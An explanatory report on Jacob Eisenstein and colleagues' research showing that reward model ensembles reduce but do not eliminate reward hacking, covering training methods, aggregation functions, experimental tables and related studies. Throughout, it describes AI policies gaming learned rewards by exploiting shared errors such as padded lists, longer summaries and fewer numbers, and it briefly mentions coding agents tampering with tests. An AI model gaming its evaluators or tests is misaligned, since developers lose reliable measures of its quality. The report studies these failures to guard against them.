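# Jacob Eisenstein on why reward model ensembles do not eliminate reward hacking

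## Reward models, reward hacking and Eisenstein's route to the question

Developers commonly tune language models such as ChatGPT with a reward model, a separate model trained on human preference data to score how good a response to a prompt is. The language model they train or steer to score well is called the policy. Reward models make mistakes, and a policy can score highly by exploiting those mistakes instead of giving better responses. Researchers call this reward hacking, or overoptimization. One much-studied defence is an ensemble, in which developers combine the scores of several reward models in the hope that the others will outweigh any single model's mistake.

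Jacob Eisenstein, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, is the first author of *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), which tested this hope and concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Reward models that do equally well on held-out preference data disagree about the outputs of an optimized policy, and an ensemble can use that disagreement. On some outputs, however, every member errs in the same direction, so combining their scores does not correct the error.

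### Training on preference pairs

The raw material of a reward model is a set of comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt x with two responses and marks the better one. To turn these choices into a scoring function r(x, y), developers typically use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons. It ties the probability of a preference to the difference between two scores:

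p(y₂ preferred to y₁ | x) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))

The sigmoid function σ converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula assigns the highest possible probability to the choices the annotators made. The reward model is usually a language model itself, pretrained on a large body of general text and then finetuned on the comparisons.

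The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every response to a given prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, and the comparisons cannot determine the overall level of the scores. This is harmless with one reward model but can do considerable harm in an ensemble. If one member scores every answer to some prompt ten points below the others, the lowest score is always that member's, and an ensemble that relies on the lowest score is using only one model for that prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty to the training objective, proportional to the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair. The penalty pulls each pair towards balance around zero, which makes scores from different members comparable.

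### Best-of-n and RLHF

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Each answer therefore requires n generations. The shift away from the policy's ordinary behaviour is modest. It is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For best-of-n, the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.2 for 64 samples.

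Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the policy itself. The developer trains it to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_sft)

where E denotes the average over prompts and responses, π is the policy, and π_sft is the starting model, typically one already finetuned on examples of good responses. The second term is the KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of the starting model. The number λ sets the price. With a low λ the policy can travel far in pursuit of reward, much further than best-of-n goes, and with a high λ it stays near home.

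The KL penalty restrains reward hacking only indirectly. It does not correct errors in the reward model, and it penalizes a move towards better answers as much as an equally large move towards overrated ones. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that developers want the policy to depart from its starting point wherever the improvement is real. They add that the responses in the preference data generally came from a model other than π_sft, so even a policy that stays at its starting point may produce text of a kind the annotators did not judge. They treat the penalty as a complement to better reward models, not a substitute for them.

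### Why optimization finds the errors

Best-of-n and RLHF both search for high scores, and neither distinguishes a score that reflects quality from one that reflects a mistake. Suppose a reward model is sound except that it wildly overrates one response in a hundred. A user who receives a single random response gets an overrated one 1% of the time. With best-of-64 and independent samples, there is about a 47% chance that at least one candidate is overrated, and an overrated candidate will then tend to be selected because of its inflated score. RLHF makes the problem worse because each round of training makes the overrated kind of response more frequent.

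The reward model's training data are fixed, but the responses it scores change as the policy changes. This distribution shift makes the reward model's errors more likely just as training pushes the policy to find them. Eisenstein and colleagues call the relation between the two models "semi-adversarial" because training rewards the policy for exploiting these errors, even though no one designs it to do so.

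A harmless example of reward hacking reached many ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins by several of the company's models to a reward signal meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. When OpenAI compared outputs for the same task, the signal favoured those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. Creature metaphors scored well, so training made them more common, and they spread to conversations in which users had not selected the personality.

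Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes coding agents that tamper with the tests meant to check their work. The report also cites an audit by the software company Cursor, which found that in 63% of its successful solutions on a programming benchmark, one model retrieved a known fix instead of deriving one. Eisenstein and co-authors instead study a learned score for written responses, where there is no test suite and the policy's only feedback is the reward model's score.

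### Ensembles and how to combine their scores

Comparing several reward models can reveal an error that would go unnoticed with only one, provided the models make different errors. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a dialogue task in which one reward model gave a positive score to an off-topic reply, an error that the other members of the ensemble could offset. Ensembling is an old idea in machine learning, and it suits this problem because a policy that has to score well on five reward models at once should have fewer errors to exploit.

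Eisenstein and colleagues tried four aggregation functions, which are rules for combining the scores. The table applies each one to an invented case in which one of five reward models badly overrates a poor response. The five scores are 2.0, −0.4, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.6.

| Aggregation function | What it returns | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average of the scores | 0.0 |
| Median | The middle score | −0.5 |
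| Minimum | The lowest score | −0.6 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | The average, less a measure of how widely the scores spread | −1.0 |

Now suppose a decent rival response scores 0.3 with all five models. The faulty model alone would pick the poor response, by 2.0 to 0.3, but the rival wins under any of the four functions. The mean dilutes the outlier, the median ignores its size, the minimum takes the lowest score, and the last function lowers the score whenever the models disagree, even if their average is high. But if all five models had given the poor response 2.0, all four functions would have returned 2.0, because aggregation can only guard against errors on which the models disagree.

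### From random seeds to reward models

Eisenstein came to the subject from computational linguistics. Thorne (2019), in *Tech Moves*, reported his move from an associate professorship at Georgia Tech to Google AI in Seattle. On his staff page, Google Research's *Jacob Eisenstein*, he lists language variation and change as a main focus of his research, including how to make language systems robust to them. A system trained on one variety of a language and used on another also faces a distribution shift, but the shift comes from its users rather than from an optimizer.

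The later work on reward models drew its concepts and method from two collaborations at Google. The earlier one produced *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), which has forty authors, including Eisenstein, and appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2022. A training procedure is underspecified, by the paper's definition, when it can return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Testing on such data cannot distinguish these models, so the procedure in effect picks one arbitrarily, even though they may behave very differently when the inputs change.

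D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the training data lead a model to learn the wrong thing. They cite an image classifier for skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink did predict the diagnosis in the training images, so any two models trained on them would probably share the defect. Defects caused by underspecification, by contrast, vary from one model to the next. This distinction anticipates both halves of the argument about ensembles, since comparing several models can reveal an error that varies between them but not one they all share.

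Their evidence on language came from BERT, a widely used Google language model. They took five copies that differed only in the random seed of pretraining, the number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the initial weights, and finetuned each copy twenty times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All hundred resulting models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test. Their scores varied far more on most of the stress tests, which were designed to defeat shortcuts such as assuming that two sentences with the same words must agree in meaning ("The judge thanked the lawyer" does not follow from "The lawyer thanked the judge"). Standard accuracy barely predicted accuracy on HANS, a stress test aimed at shortcuts of this sort, with a rank correlation of only 0.07. Part of the variation came from the pretraining seed and persisted after finetuning, which suggests that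 pretraining settles some of a model's behavior before it is trained on the task.

Five copies are few for studying such an effect, and pretraining is expensive. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, again including Eisenstein, released 25 BERT models that differ only in their initial weights and the order of their training data. Each took about four and a half days to train on 16 of Google's specialized chips. Researchers could use the models to tell whether a finding was specific to one model or held for the recipe that produced it. Most published work had used only a few public copies, which wasn't enough to tell. The paper, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2022, also supplied a statistical method that resamples both the seeds and the test examples to account for chance variation in each.

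All this applies readily to reward models, because a reward model is a finetuned language model, its held-out test uses the same kind of comparisons as its training, and the policy then changes the inputs it receives. Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues (2023) studied the problem in *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, a paper for a NeurIPS workshop on distribution shift. They reported that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data can give very different rewards to a policy's outputs, and that the reward model's pretraining seed heavily influences the resulting policy. Even best-of-n, the gentler of the two methods, promoted outputs on which reward models were more likely to disagree. They ended the abstract by saying that a simple ensembling strategy "can help to address this issue".

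The longer paper followed in December 2023, with a revision in 2024. The workshop paper's ten authors, including D'Amour and Heller from the underspecification project, all signed it, and two more joined them. Eisenstein and colleagues kept the earlier findings and, following the BERT work, built ensembles by pretraining five language models from scratch at each of three sizes. The ensembles helped, but when the researchers examined the optimized policies' outputs, they found habits that every member of the ensemble rewarded. They therefore wrote in the subtitle that ensembles "Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking". The workshop paper had reported that ensembles can help, and the new result qualifies that claim more than it contradicts it.

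In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, first posted in October 2023, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) concluded that cautious optimization against an ensemble "can effectively counter overoptimization", and that adding a small KL penalty prevented it altogether without reducing performance. Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more negative result around the same time, and attributed this partly to differences in design. They used preferences from human annotators, whereas Coste and colleagues had used synthetic labels. They also varied the pretraining seed as well as the finetuning seed, and examined particular reward hacks in the outputs.

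The view this report attributes to Eisenstein comes from *Helping or Herding?*, which he wrote with eleven co-authors. The paper lists four of the twelve as core contributors: Eisenstein, Chirag Nagpal, Alekh Agarwal and Jonathan Berant.

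## How equally accurate reward models diverge, and what an ensemble recovers

In an early test of reward model ensembles, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) found that the spread of the models' predictions was only weakly correlated with their error. Gleave and Irving copied one pretrained language model many times, gave each copy a new, randomly initialized final layer, and finetuned the copies on comparisons of summaries. The rank correlation between spread and error was 0.25 with three copies and rose only to 0.36 with 42. They suspected that the copies were too alike because they had all started from the same pretrained model. They suggested pretraining several language models instead, but did not try it.

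Eisenstein and colleagues used Google's T5 at three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). They had five pretrained models of each size, which differed only in their random seed. They finetuned each one five times with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models for every task and size. Comparing pairs that share a pretrained model with pairs that don't isolates the effect of pretraining.

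The researchers used three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts (a benchmark called TL;DR), continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant (Helpfulness), and writing news summaries that stay consistent with the article (XSum/NLI). They trained one larger reward model, T5-XXL, to judge the others. On TL;DR it predicts 79.5% of the annotators' choices, against 71.4% for the average XL model. However, it learned from the same data as the models it judges, so it may make some of the same mistakes.

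### Similar accuracy, different choices

The 25 reward models have similar accuracy on held-out data. At XL size, they average 71.4% on TL;DR (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on Helpfulness (standard deviation 0.6 points).

The differences appear when a reward model selects responses. For TL;DR at XL size, a random summary scores 0.673 on average. When one reward model picks the best of 64 summaries, its picks average 2.881 on its own scoring, an apparent gain of 2.208. Scored by models that share its pretraining, the same picks average 2.631, a gain of 1.958, or about 89% of the apparent gain. Scored by models with different pretraining, they average 2.349, a gain of 1.676, or about 76%. The table repeats the calculation for all three sizes.

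| Reward model size | Score of a random summary | Selecting model's score for its picks | Gain confirmed, same pretraining | Gain confirmed, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.599 | 1.991 | 94% | 80% |
| Large | 0.785 | 2.907 | 92% | 74% |
| XL | 0.673 | 2.881 | 89% | 76% |

Larger reward models do not close the gap. The share of the gain that also appears under other reward models hardly depends on the number of candidates, n. At XL size, that share is 76% at both n = 2 and n = 64 for models with a different pretraining, although the rest of the gain grows from 0.15 to 0.53 points. Ordinary regression to the mean would produce this pattern. If two models' scores are roughly normal, with equal spread and a correlation of 0.76, picking the top response by one score raises the other by 76% as much on average, whatever n is. On this reading, best-of-n loses a steady fraction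 of the apparent improvement to the quirks of one model, but more searching does not make the responses worse. Even 76% may be too high, since all these models learned from the same comparisons and can make the same mistakes.

The models differ more in which response they pick than in how they score responses. With 16 candidates, two XL models that share their pretraining pick the same TL;DR summary 57% of the time, and two with different pretraining agree 40% of the time. Chance agreement would be about 6%. With 64 candidates, the figures fall to 43% and 26%.

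The reward models' rankings diverge further during RLHF. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy every 2,000 training steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell during training, especially with a weak KL penalty, and it was substantially lower for pairs with different pretraining.

### Putting the scores on a common scale

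An ensemble can use these disagreements only if its members' scores are comparable, but comparison data allow each model's scores for a prompt to be shifted by an arbitrary constant. These offsets can distort the median as well as the minimum.

Suppose three reward models score summaries A and B. Models 1 and 2 both give A one point and B zero, while model 3 gives A zero and B half a point. The median favours A, by 1 to 0. If we add ten points to both of model 1's scores and subtract ten from both of model 2's, every model still ranks the summaries as before. But model 3 now gives the middle score for both summaries, so the median favours B. The mean still favours A, because the constants shift both averages by the same amount.

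The penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues added to the training objective removes this freedom. For each pair, training in effect minimizes

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + η(r⁺ + r⁻)²

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and the rejected response, and η is 0.01. Adding a constant C to both scores leaves the logarithm unchanged but turns the penalty into η(r⁺ + r⁻ + 2C)². This is smallest when C = −(r⁺ + r⁻)/2, which makes the two scores equal and opposite. The XSum/NLI models did not need the penalty because they learned from labels on individual examples, which fix the level of the score.

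Rescaling each model's scores after training is not a full substitute. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that such a global correction can leave prompt-specific offsets, which inflate the measured disagreement even when all the evaluators rank the responses identically.

### What ensembles gain in best-of-n

Eisenstein and colleagues compared two kinds of ensemble, each with five members. Members of a finetune ensemble share one pretrained model and differ only in their finetuning seed. In a pretrain ensemble, each member starts from a different pretrained model. The table gives win rates at XL size. A win rate is the percentage of prompts on which T5-XXL scores the selected response above one from the starting policy. A single reward model achieves 85.3% on TL;DR and 77.9% on Helpfulness.

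| Aggregation function | TL;DR (n = 64), finetune | TL;DR (n = 64), pretrain | Helpfulness (n = 32), finetune | Helpfulness (n = 32), pretrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3 | 90.0 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2 | 89.5 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| Median | 86.7 | 88.9 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
| Minimum | 86.8 | 88.3 | 78.8 | 79.2 |

With mean aggregation, the pretrain ensemble cuts the share of TL;DR prompts without a win from 14.7% to 10.0%, about a third, while the finetune ensemble cuts it by about a seventh. The choice of aggregation function matters less than diversity here. The pretrain ensemble's win rate ranges from 88.3% to 90.0% across the four functions, and even the lowest of these is higher than the finetune ensemble's best.

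The results for helpfulness are less clear-cut. Switching from the minimum to the mean raises the pretrain ensemble's win rate by 2.4 points, while switching from a finetune to a pretrain ensemble raises it by only 1.1 points when both use the mean. With PaLM-2 as the judge, which had not seen the preference data, there was no significant difference between the ensembles on this task. The plain mean gives the best result in all four columns.

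Pretrain ensembles are also expensive, and a single larger reward model is sometimes as good a use of the money. A pretrain ensemble of five large models, with about 3.9 billion parameters in total, wins 85.0% of the time on TL;DR, roughly the same as a single XL model with 3 billion parameters. On Helpfulness, the ensemble wins 79.2% of the time and the XL model 77.9%.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) offers a mathematical account of why averaging helps. It bounds the difference in reward between two optimized policies by the distance between the reward functions behind them, measured on the starting model's outputs. If averaging brings the reward closer to true quality there, more of the policy's apparent improvement is real. How much closer it gets depends on how far the members' errors overlap. Afrin and Shihab express the overlap as an effective number of evaluators,

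J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

where J is the actual number and ρ the average correlation between their errors. With no correlation the formula gives J, and with perfect correlation it gives 1. In an audit of four evaluators, they estimated an effective number of about 1.5. They measured errors against another learned judge, and since that judge's own noise looks like an error common to all four, the true figure could be higher.

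Their test used grade-school mathematics problems, which have definite right answers. Each system chose among 32 candidate solutions. Averaging five evaluators picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than using one, and no other method of combining them was detectably better than the plain mean. The test covered only 120 problems and used a generator that was right about 3% of the time, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage for one method.

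### RLHF with a weak KL penalty

In RLHF, Eisenstein and colleagues saw outright reward hacking, where T5-XXL's scores fell even as the training objective improved. The hacking was clearest with the smallest reward models. The table gives T5-XXL's average score for policies trained against base-size models, with the mean as the aggregation function. A lower λ means a weaker KL penalty.

| Task and λ | Single reward model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
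|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, 0.1 | 1.432 | 1.497 | 1.506 |
| Helpfulness, 0.05 | 1.028 | 1.503 | 1.750 |
| Helpfulness, 0.025 | −0.349 | 0.041 | 1.220 |
| TL;DR, 0.1 | −0.397 | −0.389 | −0.366 |
| TL;DR, 0.03 | −0.458 | −0.456 | −0.343 |
| TL;DR, 0.01 | −1.784 | −1.310 | −0.817 |

The pretrain ensemble delays and reduces the decline but does not prevent it. On Helpfulness, its score rises as the penalty λ falls to 0.05, then drops by about half a point as λ falls further. On TL;DR, its T5-XXL score is lower at λ = 0.01 than at λ = 0.3, where it was −0.776 and the stronger penalty kept the policy close to its starting point.

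Larger reward models were more robust to weak penalties. With large and XL models, pretrain ensembles kept improving down to the weakest penalty tried, whereas single models had begun to decline in three of the four combinations of task and size. Pretrain ensembles did not always clearly outperform finetune ensembles. At XL size on TL;DR with λ = 0.01, the two kinds of ensemble scored almost the same under mean aggregation, at 2.366 and 2.356. Equal values of λ can produce different KL divergences from the starting policy, so these figures alone do not show which ensemble achieves more reward at a given divergence. When the researchers plotted reward against KL divergence, pretrain ensembles performed better.

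### Why Coste and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion

Coste and colleagues reported that conservative ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. These ensembles score a response by the minimum of their members' rewards, or by the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Coste's group sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt, far more than Eisenstein's group, and quality did not decline under either rule. It did decline under the plain mean when the training labels were noisy.

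The two papers' RLHF results are closer than their titles suggest, since ensembles did not reliably prevent reward hacking without a KL penalty in either one. Coste and colleagues' conservative ensembles still led to overoptimization without the penalty, though less than single reward models did. A small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, stopped this. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably reduced performance.

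The type of ensemble cannot explain the remaining difference, because Coste and colleagues used finetune ensembles, the less diverse kind, and still got the more favourable result.

The labels are a more plausible explanation. In the experiments of Coste and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human annotators. It labelled the training comparisons and also scored the final responses, so any bias it had counted as quality. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among annotators. Unlike human errors, which often follow a pattern, random flips favour no particular style of answer. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) note in *WARM* that annotators often fall back on simple criteria such as length, bullet points and politeness. Every member of an ensemble can learn the same mistaken preference from such labels.

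The noise may also explain why the papers disagree about the mean. Flipped labels made Coste and colleagues' ensemble members disagree much more from the start, so a penalty on disagreement could have a larger effect. Eisenstein's group saw a hint of the same effect with their smallest models on TL;DR, where the conservative functions did slightly better.

Training length may also help explain why the two papers' results differ. Coste and colleagues usually trained for 3,000 steps and recorded KL divergence and reward during training. Eisenstein and colleagues object that a policy partway through training may not yet have reached the highest reward available at its current KL divergence. They trained a separate policy for each λ for 20,000 steps, until it had roughly converged. A longer run gives the policy more time to find errors in the reward model, but run length can't fully explain the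 difference, because the ensembles remained stable when Coste's group extended one experiment to 10,000 steps. Neither group varied the labels and the training procedure separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

### Cheaper ensembles and inherited biases

Pretraining several language models is expensive, so later work has often varied only the finetuning. The ensemble baseline in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) averages three reward models trained with different random seeds. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trains only ten small scoring layers on one frozen Gemma model, 20,480 parameters in total.

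WARM (weight averaged reward models) saves computation in a different way. Ramé and colleagues finetune several reward models from one pretrained model, then average their weights instead of their scores. The resulting single model takes no more computation to run than any one of the originals. In their summarization experiments, a policy trained with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with the best individual reward model. Because conventional ensembles take a lot of computation to run, they compared WARM only with ensembles of two members, which also shared their pretraining.

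Weight averaging works only when the models share their pretraining, because otherwise their weights are generally too far apart for the average to be a working model. WARM therefore cannot use differences in pretraining, the kind of diversity that helped most in Eisenstein's experiments. In a simplified analysis, Ramé and colleagues find that a feature which each run learns with probability p has weight p in an ordinary ensemble and p² in WARM. The weight of a quirk that appears in one run out of five drops from 0.2 to 0.04, while a feature that every run learns keeps its full weight. They acknowledge that if all the reward models favour long summaries, WARM will probably do so too.

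*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of pretrained model can matter. The researchers trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on identical data with identical settings. They then scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based model ranked words about individual goals, such as "success", higher, while the Gemma-based model ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher. The gap narrowed during the first third of training on about 77,000 comparisons and then stopped closing.

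More preference data helped, but Christian and colleagues estimate that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Even that much data did not close the gap between either of them and Qwen. The Helpfulness dataset in Eisenstein's experiments contained 44,000 examples, only half of which were used to train reward models. One-word answers are a narrow test, but the result makes it less surprising that pretraining affected his reward models.

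Christian and colleagues do not attribute these differences between model families to the random seed, because the differences persist across versions and sizes. The members of Eisenstein's pretrain ensembles have different seeds but share the same architecture and draw on the same body of text, so all five are likely to share any bias that comes from either.

An ensemble that mixes model families should be more diverse. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment with evaluators from four families: Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral. The evaluators were language models prompted to assess solutions to mathematics problems, not reward models trained on preferences. The policy's reward was the average of their assessments. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average reward kept rising.

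## Why shared errors survive averaging and go undetected as uncertainty

An ensemble can use disagreement between its reward models to detect errors, but not errors they all share. When every member overrates the same response, the combined score is too high as well, and the policy learns to produce responses like it. Eisenstein and colleagues found in the same experiments that ensembles reduced some errors and left shared ones in place.

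### Splitting a score into three parts

We can write the score that reward model i gives to response y as

rᵢ(x, y) = q(x, y) + c(x, y) + uᵢ(x, y)

Here q is the response's true quality, c is the error that all the models make, and uᵢ is the error peculiar to model i. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt cannot change which response wins, so c covers only errors that vary between responses. Averaging m models gives

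q + c + (u₁ + … + uₘ)/m

Averaging reward models partly cancels their individual errors but does not reduce the error they share, however many models there are. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) accordingly recommends averaging to make the policy less sensitive to the "idiosyncratic error of any one reward model".

Afrin and Shihab work out the variances for the case in which the shared and individual errors are independent:

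variance of the ensemble's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/m

expected squared spread of the scores = Var(u) · (m − 1)/m

The shared error appears in the first formula but not in the second. "Mean minus standard deviation" subtracts the spread of the scores, so it penalizes only individual error. A response's average score can be badly wrong when the spread is low and about right when it is high.

Suppose the shared error c and each model's independent error u both have a variance of 0.5. The variance of the averaged error is then 1 for one model, 0.6 for five and 0.5 for infinitely many. Best-of-n exploits the remaining error. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v ln n) on average, where v is the error variance. With 64 candidates, this bound is 2.88 for one model, 2.23 for five and 2.04 for infinitely many.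 Afrin and Shihab caution that their guarantees may fail in RLHF, where the policy and its errors change together.

In a test on mathematics problems, using five evaluators instead of one reduced the overstatement in the selected solution's score by 0.107 on average. This improvement was clearer than the small gain in correct selections. Scores can therefore become considerably less inflated without the choices getting much better.

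Analyzing the scores alone cannot reveal the shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that adding any amount h(x, y) to the true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. The same scores can therefore be equally consistent with a good list and with a list that every model overrates. Telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble or further assumptions about the errors.

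### A worked example

The table gives invented scores from five reward models for three responses to one prompt. Response A is good, B is off-topic, and C is a padded list that does not answer the question.

| Response | Scores from models 1 to 5 | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| B (off-topic) | 2.0, −1.0, −1.0, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.32 |
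| C (padded list) | 1.5, 1.6, 1.4, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.44 |

Model 1 alone would pick B. All four aggregation functions reject B because the other four models score it below zero, but they all pick C instead. If C's true quality is −1.0, the shared error is about 2.5 points and the individual errors are at most 0.1. Penalizing disagreement increases C's lead over A from 0.5 points under the mean to 0.58 under the mean minus standard deviation, because the models agree more closely about C than about A.

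Adding a sixth model that scores both A and C correctly, at 1.0 and −1.0, still leaves C ahead under the mean, by 1.08 to 1.0, and under the median. The minimum and the mean minus standard deviation now rank A higher. A conservative function can therefore stop a widely shared error if at least one member does not share it, but it cannot stop an error that every member shares.

Eisenstein and colleagues give a real example like Response C, a long reply from the Helpfulness task that doesn't answer the user. All the reward models they show rated it positively.

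### Five habits that the ensembles rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues found five ways in which the outputs of policies after RLHF differed sharply from both the starting policy's outputs and the preference data. They then tracked each difference during training, for policies trained on individual T5-large reward models and for a policy trained on the mean of a pretrain ensemble.

| Task | Habit | In the preference data | After RLHF with the ensemble |
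|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Answers in list form | About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers | About 50% |
| TL;DR | Longer summaries | Preferred summaries slightly longer | Length doubles |
| TL;DR | Copying from the post | Preferred summaries copy slightly more | Longest shared sequence of characters doubles |
| XSum/NLI | Shorter summaries | No preference pairs | Length falls rapidly |
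| XSum/NLI | Fewer numbers | No preference pairs | Share of outputs with numbers falls rapidly |

The TL;DR habits can be traced to the labels. Annotators slightly preferred longer summaries and summaries that copied more, and RLHF amplified these slight preferences into dominant traits. Lists are harder to explain, because they were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. They also varied the most across ensemble members, as only three of the five produced policies whose list rate reached about 50%. The policy trained on the whole ensemble behaved like those three. The comparison used only the mean, so we don't know whether a more conservative way of combining the rewards would have reduced the use of lists.

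On XSum/NLI, the reward models score summaries on whether they follow from the article, and a short summary without figures contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Ensembles helped only slightly on this task, and pretrain ensembles did little better than finetune ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that the narrow goal of factuality leads every model to the same simple strategy.

These statistics show that the policies produced text outside the range that annotators had judged, and that the ensemble did not prevent this. They do not measure how much quality was lost, and some users may want a list or a longer summary. Among the policies trained on this type of ensemble, T5-XXL, the larger reward model used as the judge, gave its highest average score, 2.037, to the one trained with the weakest KL penalty, even though that policy's summaries had doubled in length.

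That score is weak evidence that the policy improved, because T5-XXL learned from the same preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM-2 as a judge for RLHF, as they had for best-of-n. They prompted it to choose between a response from the trained policy and one from the starting policy, sampled eight choices for each order of presentation, and took the majority. Because of the cost, they did this only for the XL reward models. The PaLM-2 evaluation showed more reward hacking in RLHF than the T5-XXL evaluation did, with win rates that fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. They concluded that a judge finetuned on the same preference data can overestimate how well a policy is doing.

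In the decomposition, if the judge's score is q + c, subtracting it from a member's score leaves only uᵢ, and the shared error disappears from the measurement. Random noise in a judge has the opposite effect, since it looks like an error that all the members share. Afrin and Shihab show that two judges with unrelated errors would solve the noise problem, but such judges may be hard to find. In their audit, the scores of two outside judges from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems. On open-ended prompts, where developers most need a learned reward, the correlation was −0.21, meaning the judges tended to rank responses in opposite orders.

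### Why the members agree far from the data

Eisenstein and colleagues argue that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data. They attribute the reward models' agreement to optimization, which can move the policy away from the boundary to regions where all the models "erroneously extrapolate in the same manner".

The decision boundary of a reward model trained on pairs lies where two responses get equal scores and the predicted preference is 50%. Suppose five models are trained on comparisons in which the summaries differed by about ten words, and they learn to add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for every ten extra words. For a pair that differs by ten words, they predict a 69% to 77% probability that annotators will prefer the longer summary. For a pair that differs by a hundred words, all five predict a probability above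 99.9%. Their predictions are more confident and closer together for the second pair, even though no annotator judged a pair like it.

In this example, the standard deviation of the raw scores grows from 0.14 to 1.4. But the mean grows from 1 to 10, so the mean minus the standard deviation still rises from 0.86 to 8.6, and the minimum rises from 0.8 to 8. A policy trained on any of the four functions would keep adding words.

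Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, make the same point about neural classifiers, which typically base their confidence on distance from the decision boundary rather than from the training data. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, add that a policy under training produces text increasingly unlike the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

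The source that Eisenstein and colleagues cite for their claim about ensembles only partly supports it. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) report that their ensembles express higher uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, which is evidence against the claim. For numerical predictions, however, their networks output a variance as well as a mean. In a small test with 20 training points, they show that the plain spread of the networks' predictions, which the reward model ensembles use, is a worse measure of uncertainty. Their unfamiliar inputs also did not come from an optimizer, whereas training a policy on a conservative score favors unfamiliar responses on which the models happen to agree.

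Eisenstein and colleagues found that the policies' outputs moved far from the preference data, in similar directions for the ensemble and its members. The decision-boundary explanation for this is a conjecture, since they did not measure distance from the boundary in any experiment. It is compatible with their finding that the reward models' rankings diverge during RLHF, because the rankings compare summaries from the same policy. If all of those summaries are long, a shared preference for length no longer separates them, and each model's own errors have more influence on the order.

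Eisenstein and colleagues add that other ways of estimating uncertainty may fail for the same reason. They name Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with random parts switched off, and epistemic neural networks, which take an extra random input and estimate uncertainty from how much the output changes with it. They tested neither method. The worry is reasonable because both methods look for variation within a model trained on one set of data, and a mistake strongly supported by that data may produce little variation.

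### A convergence proof without shared error

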